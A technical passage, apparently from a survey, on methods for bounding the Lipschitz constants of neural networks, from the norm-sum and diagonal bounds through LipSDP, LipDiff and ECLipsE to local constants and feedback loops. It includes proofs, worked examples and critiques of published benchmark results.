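Now write each D as ½(I + Z), where I is the identity matrix. The diagonal matrix Z has a 1 for every neuron that is on and a −1 for every neuron that is off. It only flips signs, so its norm is 1. Substituting and multiplying out gives

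¼ (W_3W_2W_1 + W_3W_2Z_1W_1 + W_3Z_2W_2W_1 + W_3Z_2W_2Z_1W_1).

The norm of a sum is at most the sum of the norms. Within each term, a Z splits the product into blocks, and the norm of the term is at most the product of the norms of its blocks. The result no longer depends on which neurons are on:

θ = ¼ (‖W_3W_2W_1‖ + ‖W_3W_2‖ ‖W_1‖ + ‖W_3‖ ‖W_2W_1‖ + ‖W_3‖ ‖W_2‖ ‖W_1‖).

The last term is the product bound, with a weight of one quarter. The other three terms are never larger than it and are often much smaller.

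The general theorem has the same structure. A network with m weight matrices has m − 1 hidden layers, and the sequence of matrices can be cut or left joined at each of them, which gives 2^(m−1) ways to divide the sequence into blocks. Each division gives a product of the norms of its blocks. With ReLUs, θ is the plain average of these products. With other activations, it is a weighted average in which a cut at layer i contributes a factor of α_i to the weight and a join contributes 1 − α_i. If every α is 0, the network is linear and θ equals ‖W_m…W_1‖. If every α is 1, θ equals the product bound, so the theorem gives no improvement for a network whose hidden activations are all absolute values. Combettes and Pesquet's proof, which is by induction, also covers activations that mix several neurons.

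They also prove that θ never decreases when an α increases. For fixed weights, replacing ReLUs with leaky ReLUs can therefore lower θ but not raise it. Training can reverse the effect, because it finds different weights for different activations. Fazlyab and colleagues trained three-hidden-layer networks of the same shape with each activation, and the leaky versions had larger Lipschitz constants.

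With two of the alternating matrices, θ is (1 + 4)/2 = 2.5. With ten, θ is about 31, while the product bound is 1,024 and the true value is 1. In this example, each additional matrix eventually multiplies θ by about 1.37, compared with 2 for the product bound.

### The diagonal bound

The norm-sum bound loses precision when it separates the blocks, because each block can then have its own worst-case direction. The diagonal bound keeps the whole product together and maximizes over the states of the neurons:

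ϑ = the maximum of ‖W_m Λ_{m−1} W_{m−1} … Λ_1 W_1‖,

where each Λ is a diagonal matrix with entries of 0 or 1. This definition applies to ReLUs. For other activations that act on each neuron separately, the entries are 1 − 2α or 1.

The proof that ϑ bounds the Lipschitz constant follows the difference between any two inputs through the network. Each weight matrix multiplies the difference. Each ReLU then multiplies its coordinate of the difference by some λ between 0 and 1, where λ is 1 if the neuron is on for both inputs, 0 if it is off for both, and in between if it is on for only one. Together, these steps multiply the difference by a product like those above, except that the diagonal entries can also be fractions.

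The norm reaches its maximum at a setting where every λ is 0 or 1, so fractional values don't need to be checked. If all the entries but one stay fixed, the product changes along a straight line as the remaining λ goes from 0 to 1. The norm is convex along that line, so its maximum is at an end point. Each entry can therefore be moved to 0 or 1 in turn without lowering the maximum. There is one entry per hidden neuron, so a network with n hidden neurons has 2ⁿ settings to check. Pintore and Després point out that exhaustive calculation is therefore exponential in the total number of neurons. With 100 hidden neurons, there are about 1.3 × 10^30 settings.

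Even the exact value of ϑ is only an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant, because it includes settings that no input produces. Consider the network with one input

f(x) = max(0, x) − max(0, −x).

This function equals x, so its Lipschitz constant is 1. Turning both neurons on gives W_2W_1 = 1 × 1 + (−1) × (−1) = 2, so ϑ is 2, even though the two neurons are never on at the same time. If each had a bias of 1, both would be on for x between −1 and 1, and the constant would be 2.

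In a ReLU network, ϑ is the largest Lipschitz constant that the given weights can have with any biases, so any gap between ϑ and the true constant is due to the network's particular biases. At any chosen input, one can set the biases layer by layer to turn each neuron on or off, and the gradient there is then the product of the weight matrices with that on/off pattern applied. An efficient exact algorithm for ϑ is unlikely, because every activation pattern occurs in the networks that Scaman and Virmaux used for their hardness proof. For those networks, ϑ equals the true constant and is just as hard to compute.

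### How much tighter the bounds are

Combettes and Pesquet prove that

‖W_m…W_1‖ ≤ ϑ ≤ θ ≤ ‖W_m‖ … ‖W_1‖.

The first inequality holds because the maximum includes the setting with every neuron on. The second holds because the expansion that produces θ applies to every setting. The third holds because the norm of a product is at most the product of the norms.

The left-hand side is a lower bound on ϑ but not on the true Lipschitz constant. For the network f(x) = x, the left-hand side is 2 and the true constant is 1. Fazlyab and colleagues nevertheless list ‖W_m…W_1‖ as a lower bound on the true constant, and conclude that an upper bound close to it must be close to the truth. That conclusion holds only if the gradient comes close to W_m…W_1 at some input.

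To measure the differences, Combettes and Pesquet generated 1,000 random networks with 8 inputs, hidden layers of 10 and 6 neurons, and 3 outputs, drawing the weights from a normal distribution. They then divided each bound by the product bound.

| Quantity | Average ratio to the product bound | Smallest ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Norm-sum bound θ | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| Diagonal bound ϑ | 0.45 | 0.24 |
| Linear norm ‖W_3W_2W_1‖ | 0.37 | 0.12 |

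A certified radius is inversely proportional to the bound, so a ratio of 0.67 makes the radius about 1.5 times larger, and 0.45 makes it 2.2 times larger. The 16 hidden neurons have 2^16 = 65,536 settings, few enough to check them all, but one more layer of 20 neurons would raise the number to about 69 billion. The weights were random, so the ratios do not show how much tighter either bound would be on trained networks.

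### What θ costs on deep networks

Fazlyab and colleagues described the cost as exponential in depth but not in width. This description fits θ when a program adds up all 2^(m−1) terms. They cannot have meant ϑ, because its cost is exponential in width as well.

Most of that work is repetition, because the same blocks appear in many terms. Combettes and Pesquet also give a recursion that groups the terms by the position of the last cut. For ReLUs, starting from θ_1 = ‖W_1‖, it is

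θ_k = ‖W_k…W_1‖ / 2^(k−1) + the sum over i from 1 to k − 1 of θ_i ‖W_k…W_{i+1}‖ / 2^(k−i).

Each θ_i is the norm-sum bound for the first i matrices. For m = 3, the steps are

θ_2 = ½‖W_2W_1‖ + ½θ_1‖W_2‖

θ_3 = ¼‖W_3W_2W_1‖ + ¼θ_1‖W_3W_2‖ + ½θ_2‖W_3‖.

Substituting θ_1 and θ_2 into the last line recovers the four terms of the expanded formula. The calculation uses six norms: three of single matrices, two of products of two matrices and one of the full product.

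In general, the recursion needs one norm for every run of consecutive matrices. A sequence of m matrices has m(m + 1)/2 such runs, and computing their products takes m(m − 1)/2 matrix multiplications. The difference from the expanded formula becomes enormous as depth increases:

| Weight matrices | Terms in the expanded formula | Norms in the recursion |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | 6 |
| 10 | 512 | 55 |
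| 20 | 524,288 | 210 |
| 50 | 5.6 × 10^14 | 1,275 |

Both calculations give the same number. For layers of width w, each norm or multiplication takes on the order of w³ operations, so the total number of operations grows roughly as m²w³. This count follows from the formula and does not depend on any property of the weights.

The published benchmarks are consistent with a program that uses the expanded formula. Xu and Sivaranjani (2024), in *ECLipsE*, timed the method, under the name CPLip, on random networks with a limit of 15 minutes:

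| Neurons per layer | 5 layers | 10 layers | 20 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.001 s | 0.105 s | 158.6 s |
| 40 | 0.003 s | 0.385 s | 614.9 s |
| 60 | 0.006 s | 0.59 s | Over 15 min |
| 80 | 0.018 s | 1.633 s | Over 15 min |

With 20 neurons per layer, going from 10 to 20 layers multiplied the computing time by about 1,500, or by a factor of 2.08 per layer. The number of terms in the expanded formula doubles with each layer, which would multiply the time by 1,024. The program cannot have computed ϑ by trying every setting of the hidden neurons, since a 10-layer network of this width has 180 of them and therefore 2^180 settings. The recursion doesn't explain the times either, because it needs only about four times as many norms for 20 layers as for 10.

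If the time kept doubling, a 50-layer network with 20 neurons per layer would take more than 5,000 years. The 20-layer run took about 0.3 milliseconds per term. At that rate, the 1,275 norms in the recursion would take less than half a second.

Xue, Lindemann and colleagues (2022), in *Chordal Sparsity for Lipschitz Constant Estimation of Deep Neural Networks*, also report exponential growth with depth, so they ran the method only on networks with up to 25 layers. They do not say which formula they coded. The evidence may come from a single implementation, because Xu and Sivaranjani credit their baseline code partly to repositories by Alexander Robey and Anton Xue. Robey was an author of both earlier papers, and Xue was the lead author of the second. The time-outs are a limitation of the program rather than of the bound.

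The CPLip values that Xu and Sivaranjani report, and describe as the most accurate estimates for smaller networks, are also doubtful. For m = 2, θ is the average of ‖W_2W_1‖ and the product bound, so it must be at least half the product bound, but their values for two-layer networks are only 45% to 46% of it. Throughout the table, the CPLip values are almost exactly half of those from LipSDP-Layer, the least precise version of a semidefinite program called LipSDP. The simplest explanation is that the code divides by 2 one time too many.

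Doubling the values would put θ just above the LipSDP-Layer bound. For 20 layers of 20 neurons, θ would be 5.34, compared with 5.33 for LipSDP-Layer and 6.73 for the product bound. This would agree with Fazlyab and colleagues' finding that LipSDP-Neuron, which is more precise than LipSDP-Layer, gave tighter bounds than CPLip on trained MNIST networks with five hidden layers.

### SeqLip splits the maximum by layer

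SeqLip, the method of Scaman and Virmaux, is a compromise between ϑ and the product bound. It replaces the single maximum over all neurons with a separate maximum for each hidden layer, and multiplies the results.

The method first factors each weight matrix with a singular value decomposition, W = UΣVᵀ. Here U and V only rotate or reflect vectors, and the diagonal matrix Σ contains the stretching factors. Every matrix between two hidden layers has to contribute to two of the separate maxima, so SeqLip splits its Σ into two square roots and gives one to each side. For a hidden layer between two such matrices, W_i and W_{i+1}, the factor is

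the maximum over Λ_i of ‖Σ_{i+1}^½ V_{i+1}ᵀ Λ_i U_i Σ_i^½‖.

The first and last matrices each border only one hidden layer, so they contribute their whole Σ. Each factor is at most the product of the norms on either side, so the result never exceeds the product bound. It also accounts for whether neighbouring matrices stretch the same directions. For the alternating network with two matrices, SeqLip gives 1 and θ gives 2.5. With ten matrices, SeqLip gives 2 and θ gives about 31.

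Splitting the maximum reduces the number of settings from 2^n to the sum of 2^w over the hidden layers, where w is the width of each layer. In the 8-10-6-3 networks, this would be 2^10 + 2^6 = 1,088 settings instead of 65,536. But a single layer of 100 neurons still has about 1.3 × 10^30 settings, so Pintore and Després consider the exact calculation infeasible for standard networks.

Scaman and Virmaux therefore approximate each maximum with a greedy search. If the search misses the best setting, its answer is too low, and the product may fall below the true Lipschitz constant. Fazlyab and colleagues warn of this, and Xue and colleagues note that the result is often, but not always, a valid upper bound in practice. Xu and Sivaranjani left SeqLip out of their comparison because its fast version gives only an estimate. The exact version is sound but takes time exponential in the network's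 width.

### Bounds for other distances

The short proof of the bound θ works for any p-norm, because flipping the signs of a vector's coordinates does not change its p-norm. This extension, by Pintore and Després, is useful for certifying boxes because an ∞-norm bound applies to a box directly, whereas converting a Euclidean certificate to a box divides the radius by √d.

They add a simpler bound for the 1-norm and the ∞-norm. Let |W| be the matrix W with every entry replaced by its absolute value. Then

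‖|W_m| … |W_1|‖

is an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant, and takes only m − 1 matrix multiplications and one norm. An entry of the network's gradient is a sum over all the paths from an input to an output, and each path contributes the product of its weights if every neuron on it is on. The absolute-value bound adds up all the paths as if they were on and had the same sign.

For these two norms, the result never exceeds the product bound. The ∞-norm of a matrix is its largest row sum of absolute values and the 1-norm is its largest column sum, so unlike the Euclidean norm, neither depends on the signs of the entries. Combettes and Pesquet had already proved that the absolute-value formula is a valid Euclidean bound, but it can be worse than the product bound. On the original two-neuron network it gives 2√2, about 2.83, while the product bound is 2.

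Neither θ nor the absolute-value bound is always tighter. The two-neuron network has a Lipschitz constant of 2 in the ∞-norm, for which θ gives 3 and the absolute-value bound gives 4. For the alternating matrices, the absolute-value bound gives the exact answer, 1, and θ is larger. Pintore and Després derive another bound that is never looser than θ in these two norms. It was exact on a test problem whose Lipschitz constant they knew.

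### Networks with nonnegative weights

If no weight is negative, computing ϑ requires no search. Every path through the network then makes a nonnegative contribution to the gradient, so turning a neuron off can only lower the entries of the matrix. Lowering the entries of a nonnegative matrix never raises its norm. The maximum therefore occurs with every neuron on, and

ϑ = ‖W_m…W_1‖.

For a ReLU network, this is also the exact Lipschitz constant, because sufficiently large positive inputs activate every neuron that depends on the input, and the gradient there is W_m…W_1. This requires the first matrix to be nonnegative too. Input-convex networks don't have that restriction, and their exact Euclidean Lipschitz constant is NP-hard to compute.

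Combettes and Pesquet prove the result for ϑ under the weaker condition that all paths leading to the same output have the same sign. Some weights can be negative as long as the signs cancel along every path. Both conditions severely restrict the network. With nonnegative weights and ReLUs, raising an input can never lower an output, so a brighter pixel can never reduce the score of any class.

The activation must also act on each neuron separately. Combettes and Pesquet show why with a network of two inputs, two hidden neurons and two outputs. The rows of W_1 are (1, 3) and (3, 3), and those of W_2 are (10, 2) and (7, 4), so every weight is positive. The activation multiplies the hidden vector by an orthogonal matrix U, applies tanh to each coordinate, and multiplies by U again. Since U only reflects the vector, the whole activation still has α = 1/2.

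| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Linear norm ‖W_2W_1‖ | 54.72 |
| Measured change in output divided by change in input | 58.18 |
| Diagonal bound ϑ after absorbing U into the weights | 59.54 |
| Norm-sum bound θ | 60.50 |
| Product bound | 66.29 |

They obtained the measured value by moving the input (−3.4, 2) a distance of 0.0002. This value exceeds the linear norm, so the linear norm is not a valid bound for this network.

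Absorbing U into the weights explains the result, because it gives an equivalent network with an ordinary tanh layer and weight matrices UW_1 and W_2U. The rows of UW_1 are about (2.37, 4.10) and (−2.10, −1.10), so the weights are no longer all positive, and the second neuron partly cancels the first. At the test input, the first neuron has a slope of 0.98, but the second is far into the flat part of tanh and cancels almost nothing. This makes the network more sensitive than its linear version. The first neuron alone, at full slope, gives 59.54. Some inputs bring the network arbitrarily close to that state, so ϑ is the exact Lipschitz constant in this example.

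## Semidefinite programs for the Lipschitz constant

Computing the diagonal bound ϑ exactly takes exponential time, while the norm-sum bound θ can be much too large. LipSDP, which Fazlyab and colleagues introduced in 2019, is a semidefinite program, so it takes polynomial time, and its bound is often tighter than θ. Most of its computing time is spent on a matrix with a row for every input and every hidden neuron. Most later methods are attempts to satisfy the same inequality faster.

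### From slope limits to a matrix inequality

Take a network with one hidden layer and two inputs that differ by Δx. The inputs to the hidden neurons then differ by W_1Δx, because the biases cancel. Let Δh be the resulting difference in the neurons' outputs. As in the derivation of ϑ, the slope of a ReLU between any two points is at least 0 and at most 1. For neuron i, this means

Δh_i · ((W_1Δx)_i − Δh_i) ≥ 0.

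This inequality replaces the activation pattern. It holds whether the neuron is on, off or switching between the two, and also for tanh and the sigmoid. A leaky ReLU needs a similar inequality with its own slope limits.

To prove that L is an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant, we need ‖W_2Δh‖² ≤ ρ‖Δx‖² with ρ = L². Multiply each neuron's inequality by 2t_i, where t_i is any nonnegative number, and suppose that

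‖W_2Δh‖² − ρ‖Δx‖² + 2 Σ t_i Δh_i((W_1Δx)_i − Δh_i) ≤ 0

for every possible Δx and Δh, including pairs that the network could never produce. For the pairs it can produce, the sum is nonnegative, so the first two terms together cannot be positive, and L is a valid bound.

The left-hand side is a quadratic expression in Δx and Δh. It is never positive exactly when its matrix has no positive eigenvalues. That matrix has the block rows

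(−ρI, W_1ᵀT)

(TW_1, W_2ᵀW_2 − 2T),

where T is the diagonal matrix of the multipliers t_i. The entries are linear in ρ and T, so finding the smallest ρ is a semidefinite program. Its solution gives L = √ρ.

The network f(x) = 2 max(0, 3x) has one neuron and a Lipschitz constant of 6. Its matrix has the rows (−ρ, 3t) and (3t, 4 − 2t), which have no positive eigenvalues if t > 2 and

ρ ≥ 9t²/(2t − 4).

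Choosing t = 3 gives ρ = 40.5 and L = 6.36, which is valid but slightly loose. The best choice, t = 4, gives ρ = 36 and L = 6. A larger multiplier loosens the bound again, to L = 6.93 at t = 8.

Separate multipliers let the program treat each neuron differently. In the earlier example of alternating matrices, W_1 doubles the first coordinate and halves the second, while W_2 does the reverse. With multipliers of 1/4 and 4, LipSDP gives the exact constant, 1, while θ is 2.5.

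The program does not include the biases, so its bound must hold for every choice of them. For a ReLU network, the bound therefore cannot be lower than ϑ, the largest Lipschitz constant that the weights allow with any biases. The function f(x) = max(0, x) − max(0, −x) has Lipschitz constant 1, but ϑ and the LipSDP bound are both 2.

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024) explain in *On the Scalability and Memory Efficiency of Semidefinite Programs* that LipSDP is the dual of a program similar to the relaxations used for checking single inputs. In that program, the matrix entries stand for products of changes in the neurons rather than products of their values.

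In a deeper network, each hidden layer has its own set of inequalities, which link the change in that layer's outputs to the change in the previous layer. The full matrix has d + n rows and columns, and its nonzero blocks lie only on the diagonal and directly beside it.

### Three variants and a counterexample

Fazlyab and colleagues proposed three versions with different numbers of multipliers. LipSDP-Neuron, described above, has one multiplier per hidden neuron. LipSDP-Layer has one per hidden layer, which makes it faster but looser. On the alternating example it gives 2.125 instead of 1, because two neurons that need very different multipliers have to share one.

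LipSDP-Network also has a multiplier for every pair of neurons, about 4.5 million in total for 3,000 neurons. The reasoning behind it was that all the neurons apply the same function, so the slope limits should also hold between one neuron and another. For two neurons whose inputs change by Δz_1 and Δz_2, the extra inequality is

(Δh_1 − Δh_2) · ((Δz_1 − Δz_2) − (Δh_1 − Δh_2)) ≥ 0.

The corresponding inequality is true for the neurons' values, but this one, for their changes, can be false. Consider

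f(x) = max(0, x) − max(0, x − 1).

As x goes from 0 to 1, both neurons' inputs rise by 1. The first neuron's output rises by 1, while the second's stays at 0. The left-hand side is then 1 × (0 − 1) = −1, which violates the inequality.

The resulting error in the bound can be unlimited. Both neurons in this network have the same input weight, so Δz_1 always equals Δz_2. The false inequality then forces Δh_1 to equal Δh_2, as if the network's output never changed. As a result, LipSDP-Network returns bounds arbitrarily close to 0. The true constant is 1, which LipSDP-Neuron finds exactly.

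In a note added after publication, Xue and colleagues credit Patricia Pauli and colleagues with the first counterexample, in *Training robust neural networks using Lipschitz bounds* (2021). According to the note, the LipSDP paper has since been amended, and in general only a diagonal T certifies the Lipschitz constant. LipSDP-Neuron and LipSDP-Layer, which use a diagonal T, are therefore still sound.

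The counterexample also undermines some experimental results. Fazlyab and colleagues reported that the version with all the multipliers came very close to ‖W_m…W_1‖, which they took to be a lower bound on the true constant. Xue and colleagues found that coupling each neuron to a few of its neighbours lowered the estimate by at least a factor of ten. Neither result is evidence of a tighter bound, because an unsound program can return a number below the true constant.

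### Timings from 2019

Fazlyab and colleagues timed the two sound variants on networks with one hidden layer, using a nine-core processor with 16 GB of memory.

| Hidden neurons | LipSDP-Neuron | LipSDP-Layer |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 5.2 s | 2.9 s |
| 1,000 | 27.9 s | 17.9 s |
| 2,000 | 200.9 s | 146.1 s |
| 3,000 | 734.6 s | 473.3 s |

The time for LipSDP-Neuron grew roughly as n^2.8 over the whole range, and faster at the upper end, about n^3.2 between 2,000 and 3,000 neurons. If that rate continued and the solver had enough memory, 30,000 neurons would take about two weeks. At 3,000 neurons, LipSDP-Layer has one multiplier instead of 3,000 but saves only about a third of the time, because the matrix is the same size.

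In the same paper, Fazlyab and colleagues bounded the Lipschitz constant of a network with 50,000 hidden neurons, in 500 layers of 100. LipSDP-Neuron took about 12 minutes and LipSDP-Layer about 4. To make this feasible, they split the network into five-layer pieces, bounded each with a separate semidefinite program and multiplied the results. The programs can run in parallel, and the total work grows only linearly with the number of pieces.

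Each cut brings back the weakness of the product bound. A network of ten alternating matrices has a true constant of 1, and LipSDP-Neuron gives 1 for the whole network. Cutting it in the middle leaves two halves with a constant of 2 each, so the bound becomes 4. With 100 matrices in pieces of five, the bound would be 2^20, or about a million, while the true constant would still be 1.

Splitting loosens the bound much less on random networks. Xu and Sivaranjani tested one with 50 layers of 150 neurons, where LipSDP-Neuron with a splitting size of five gave a bound 2% higher than their own method, ECLipsE, which does not split the network. Random matrices lack the systematic misalignment of the alternating example, so this result may not carry over to trained networks.

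### Polynomials, sparse matrices and convolutions

Fabian Latorre, Paul Rolland and Volkan Cevher took a different approach in 2020 with LiPopt, which works with the gradient directly. In the original two-neuron network, the slope of class A's score in the direction (u_1, u_2) is

s_1(u_1 + u_2) + s_2(u_1 − u_2),

where s_1 and s_2 are the slopes of the two ReLUs. This is a polynomial in s and u. LiPopt bounds its maximum with a series of linear or semidefinite programs, which become tighter and more expensive as the series continues.

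The polynomial has a term for every path from an input to the output. A fully connected network with 784 inputs, two hidden layers of 100 neurons and one output has 7.84 million paths, so LiPopt works best on networks with few connections. LiPopt can bound the ∞-norm constant directly, whereas LipSDP must convert a Euclidean bound. Xue and colleagues note that LipSDP has given tighter bounds for Euclidean distance in experiments.

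Xue and colleagues' method, Chordal-LipSDP, takes advantage of the many zero blocks in LipSDP's matrix. It uses chordal decomposition, as the layer-wise local verifiers do, to replace the matrix with smaller ones that each cover two consecutive layers. The optimum is exactly the same, so the bound is just as tight. Chordal-LipSDP was much faster than LipSDP on networks with more than about 20 layers, but not necessarily on those with fewer than 10, where the extra equations linking the small matrices can add more work than the decomposition saves. The largest test network had 50 layers of 50 neurons, or about 2,500 hidden neurons.

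Fazlyab and colleagues suggested writing each convolutional layer as an ordinary weight matrix, but that matrix can be enormous. A layer that turns 16 channels of 32 × 32 values into another 16 of the same size has 16,384 inputs and as many outputs, so its full matrix has 268 million entries, although with 3 × 3 filters the layer has only 2,304 distinct weights.

Pauli, Dennis Gramlich and Frank Allgöwer keep the compact description by treating a convolution as a dynamical system that moves across the signal or image. The size of the condition then depends on the filters and channels rather than on the number of pixels. They also treat successive layers as time steps and use dynamic programming to pass a matrix from one layer to the next. This replaces one condition for the whole network with a smaller condition for each layer.

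### LipDiff turns the constraint into a penalty

Interior-point solvers need a lot of memory, so Wang, Hu and colleagues avoid them by moving the eigenvalue condition into the objective. Their method, LipDiff, minimizes the bound plus a penalty proportional to the largest positive eigenvalue of the matrix. The only remaining constraint is that the variables be nonnegative, so standard deep learning software can solve the problem by gradient descent on a GPU.

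The penalty must be large enough for the new problem to have the same optimum as LipSDP. To find a sufficient size, Wang and colleagues add a redundant limit on how far each neuron's output can change, based on the norms of the weights before it. Adding up these limits gives the penalty factor. They also derive starting values that reproduce the product bound exactly, so the calculation can stop at any time and return the best bound found so far.

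These results are for the score of a single class. LipSDP ran on a server with 528 GB of memory.

| Network | Side of the matrix | Product bound | LipSDP | LipDiff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, one hidden layer | 1,041 | 9.31 | 4.82 in 55 s | 4.90 in 29 s |
| MNIST, convolutional | 4,021 | 24.79 | Out of memory | 14.76 in 179 s |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | 22,529 | 35.45 | Out of memory | 14.82 in 2,777 s |

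On the smallest network, LipDiff's bound was within 2% of LipSDP's. On the second, a slower version of LipDiff that computes eigenvalues exactly reached a bound of 13.08, so the faster version's bound was at least 13% above the optimum. The CIFAR-10 calculation used 60 GB of memory. When it started from random values instead of the product bound, it got the bound down only to 1,732 in about the same time.

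The largest network Wang and colleagues tested was AlexNet, an early classifier for the ImageNet dataset. Their bound was 73% below the product bound, but they had to divide AlexNet into sub-networks and multiply the results, as Fazlyab and colleagues had done.

LipDiff did much worse on deep random networks. Xu and Sivaranjani found that its bound was 1.7 times the product bound for 20 layers of 80 neurons, and 2.6 million times for 50 layers of 40. A run that starts from the product bound and keeps its best result should never end above it, so there must have been a problem with the starting values or the arithmetic. One possible cause is the penalty factor, which contains squared products of spectral norms and can magnify small errors in the eigenvalue.

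### ECLipsE works through one layer at a time

ECLipsE, introduced by Xu and Sivaranjani in 2024, replaces LipSDP's large matrix with a recursion over the layers. Let Δh_i be the change in the outputs of hidden layer i, with Δh_0 = Δx. At each layer the method computes a matrix M_i such that

‖Δx‖² ≥ Δh_iᵀ M_i Δh_i.

M_i gives the smallest change in the input that could have caused a given change at layer i. The calculation needs nothing else from the earlier layers.

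The recursion starts with M_0 = I. Suppose M_{i−1} is known, and let Λ_i be a diagonal matrix of multipliers for the next layer. The slope limits for that layer give

Δh_iᵀ Λ_i (W_i Δh_{i−1} − Δh_i) ≥ 0.

Subtracting this nonnegative quantity from the right-hand side of the previous inequality leaves a valid lower bound:

‖Δx‖² ≥ Δh_{i−1}ᵀ M_{i−1} Δh_{i−1} − Δh_iᵀ Λ_i W_i Δh_{i−1} + Δh_iᵀ Λ_i Δh_i.

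Minimizing the right-hand side over Δh_{i−1} removes the earlier layer and gives the next matrix:

M_i = Λ_i − ¼ Λ_i W_i M_{i−1}⁻¹ W_iᵀ Λ_i.

After the last hidden layer, the bound is L = √‖W_m M_{m−1}⁻¹ W_mᵀ‖.

Xu and Sivaranjani prove that this decomposition is exact. If the multipliers are optimal for the whole network, the recursion gives the same bound as LipSDP-Neuron. Any looseness relative to that bound comes from choosing the multipliers one layer at a time. ECLipsE chooses each Λ_i by solving a small semidefinite program that uses the next weight matrix but none of the later ones. A network with one hidden layer has no later matrices, so ECLipsE gives the same bound as LipSDP-Neuron.

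ECLipsE-Fast does not solve any semidefinite programs. It gives each layer a single multiplier from a formula,

λ_i = 2 / ‖W_i M_{i−1}⁻¹ W_iᵀ‖.

For the two alternating matrices, ‖W_1W_1ᵀ‖ = 4, so λ_1 = 1/2. The ECLipsE-Fast recursion then gives a diagonal M_1 with entries 0.25 and 0.484, and the final bound is 2.87. ECLipsE gives the exact value, 1. In ECLipsE-Fast, each new layer multiplies the bound by at most the spectral norm of its weight matrix, so the result never exceeds the product bound.

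The number of operations grows linearly with the depth m because each extra layer adds one step of about the same size. It grows faster with the width w because each step works with full w × w matrices. Xu and Sivaranjani count on the order of mw³ operations for ECLipsE-Fast and mw⁴ for ECLipsE, compared with m⁴w⁴ for LipSDP.

The table shows their results on random networks, with each bound given as a fraction of the product bound, so lower is better. The last two networks were too large for LipSDP-Neuron to handle whole, so the table shows the split version for those.

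| Layers × neurons per layer | LipSDP-Neuron | ECLipsE | ECLipsE-Fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 × 80 | 0.765 in 303 s | 0.765 in 28 s | 0.881 in 0.05 s |
| 50 × 40 | 0.525 in 499 s | 0.527 in 28 s | 0.735 in 0.04 s |
| 50 × 200 | 0.785 in 1,378 s (split) | 0.773 in 1,387 s | 0.884 in 0.6 s |
| 50 × 1,000 | Over 30 min (split) | Over 30 min | 0.912 in 15.6 s |

Choosing the multipliers layer by layer loosened ECLipsE's bound by less than 1% on the first two networks, but width still limits its running time. Going from 150 to 200 neurons per layer raised the time from 388 to 1,387 seconds, slightly more than growth with the fourth power of width would predict, and at 300 neurons it exceeded the 30-minute limit. ECLipsE-Fast handled about 49,000 hidden neurons in 16 seconds without cutting the network, but its bound was only 9% below the product bound.

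The deep networks in these tests all had random weights, four inputs and one output. The trained networks were MNIST classifiers with three layers of up to 400 neurons, and all the semidefinite methods gave similar bounds on them. The tests therefore measure the recursion's speed on deep networks, but not how tight its bounds are on deep trained networks.

### Neural networks in feedback loops

Engineers can also use these bounds to analyse a neural network that controls a machine. The controller's output affects the machine's state, which becomes the controller's next input. One goal is to prove that two runs from different starting points converge.

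The small-gain test is a simple way to prove that differences between two runs of the feedback loop shrink to zero. It multiplies the network's Lipschitz constant by the largest factor by which the rest of the loop can amplify a signal, and the proof succeeds if the product is below 1. The test takes little computation once the Lipschitz constant is known, but it ignores the direction of the network's response.

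Suppose the state follows x_{k+1} = 0.5x_k + f(x_k), with the controller f(x) = −0.8 max(0, x). The controller only ever pushes against the state. The slope of the combined system is 0.5 for negative states and −0.3 for positive ones, so any difference between two runs at least halves at every step. The small-gain test still fails, because the linear part can amplify a signal by a factor of 2, f has a Lipschitz constant of 0.8, and their product, 1.6, is greater than 1.

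A semidefinite program that includes the slope limits of every neuron can prove this, but its size grows with the whole network. *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems* (Wang, Seiler and colleagues, 2026) combines the two approaches. It uses the layer-by-layer methods to summarize the earlier layers, and keeps enough of the network's structure to represent how the network interacts with the machine. The final conditions include the small-gain test as a special case, and the network's contribution to their size depends only on the widths of its last two layers, not on its depth.

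The September 2026 paper also covers systems with unmodelled components, such as delays or actuators that reach their limits. It reports state-of-the-art bounds on how strongly disturbances affect large networks in feedback loops. Its conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so a stable system can fail them. Two runs can also come together without settling at a fixed point, as a counterexample in the paper shows.

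### Global and local constants

Even the exact global constant can give a poor certificate at a particular input, because the steepest part of the network may be far away. In the two-neuron network, the score of A changes at a rate of up to 2, but only where both neurons are on. At the input (−1, 0), both are off. The gap between the two class scores there is 1, so the global constant certifies a radius of 0.5, while the true radius is 1.41. Within 0.707 of this input, both neurons stay off and the scores do not change, so the local constant is 0 and certifies a radius of 0.707.

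The global constant also covers inputs that could never occur, such as images with pixel values in the thousands. Depth can make the problem much worse. A large random square matrix has a spectral norm about twice the factor by which it stretches a typical vector. Over 50 layers, the product bound therefore exceeds the typical stretch by a factor of about 2^50, or 10^15, even before counting the neurons that are off, so halving the bound makes little difference.

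Xu and Sivaranjani (2025), in *ECLipsE-Gen-Local*, adapt their recursion to compute bounds that hold only within a ball around a chosen input. At each layer, the diagonal entries of W_i M_{i−1}⁻¹ W_iᵀ are the squares of Lipschitz bounds for each neuron's input. Multiplying each Lipschitz bound by the ball's radius gives an upper bound on how far that neuron's input can move from its value at the centre.

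The resulting range narrows the limits on the neuron's slope. Within 0.5 of (1, 0), both neurons in the two-neuron network have inputs between 0.293 and 1.707. Both stay on, so their slopes are exactly 1 rather than anywhere between 0 and 1. If every neuron in a layer is stable in this way, the method merges the matrices on either side and skips the layer. The range also narrows the slope limits for smooth activations. If the input to a tanh neuron lies between 1 and 2, its slope is between 0.07 and 0.42.

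Xu and Sivaranjani prove that narrower slope limits never worsen the optimum of the full semidefinite program. The theorem does not cover the layer-by-layer choice of multipliers, which could occasionally do worse with narrower limits. The ranges depend on the biases, so local bounds can be lower than ϑ, which no version of LipSDP can achieve without local information. As the ball shrinks, the bound approaches the norm of the gradient at the ball's centre. The calculation still takes time proportional to the depth.

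A local constant must be computed separately for each input, so it lacks the main convenience of a global one. It is also valid only inside the chosen ball, so it cannot certify a larger radius. As the ball grows, more neurons become unstable and the local bound rises toward the global one.

How much a local calculation helps on a trained network depends on where the looseness comes from. In the convolutional network that Tsuzuku and colleagues analysed, most of the looseness came from the computed bound rather than from the gap between the global and local constants. On such a network, the main benefit of local information would be a tighter calculation, because each stable neuron has a single known slope instead of a range of possible slopes.

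## Cheaper certificates from linear bounds and random sampling

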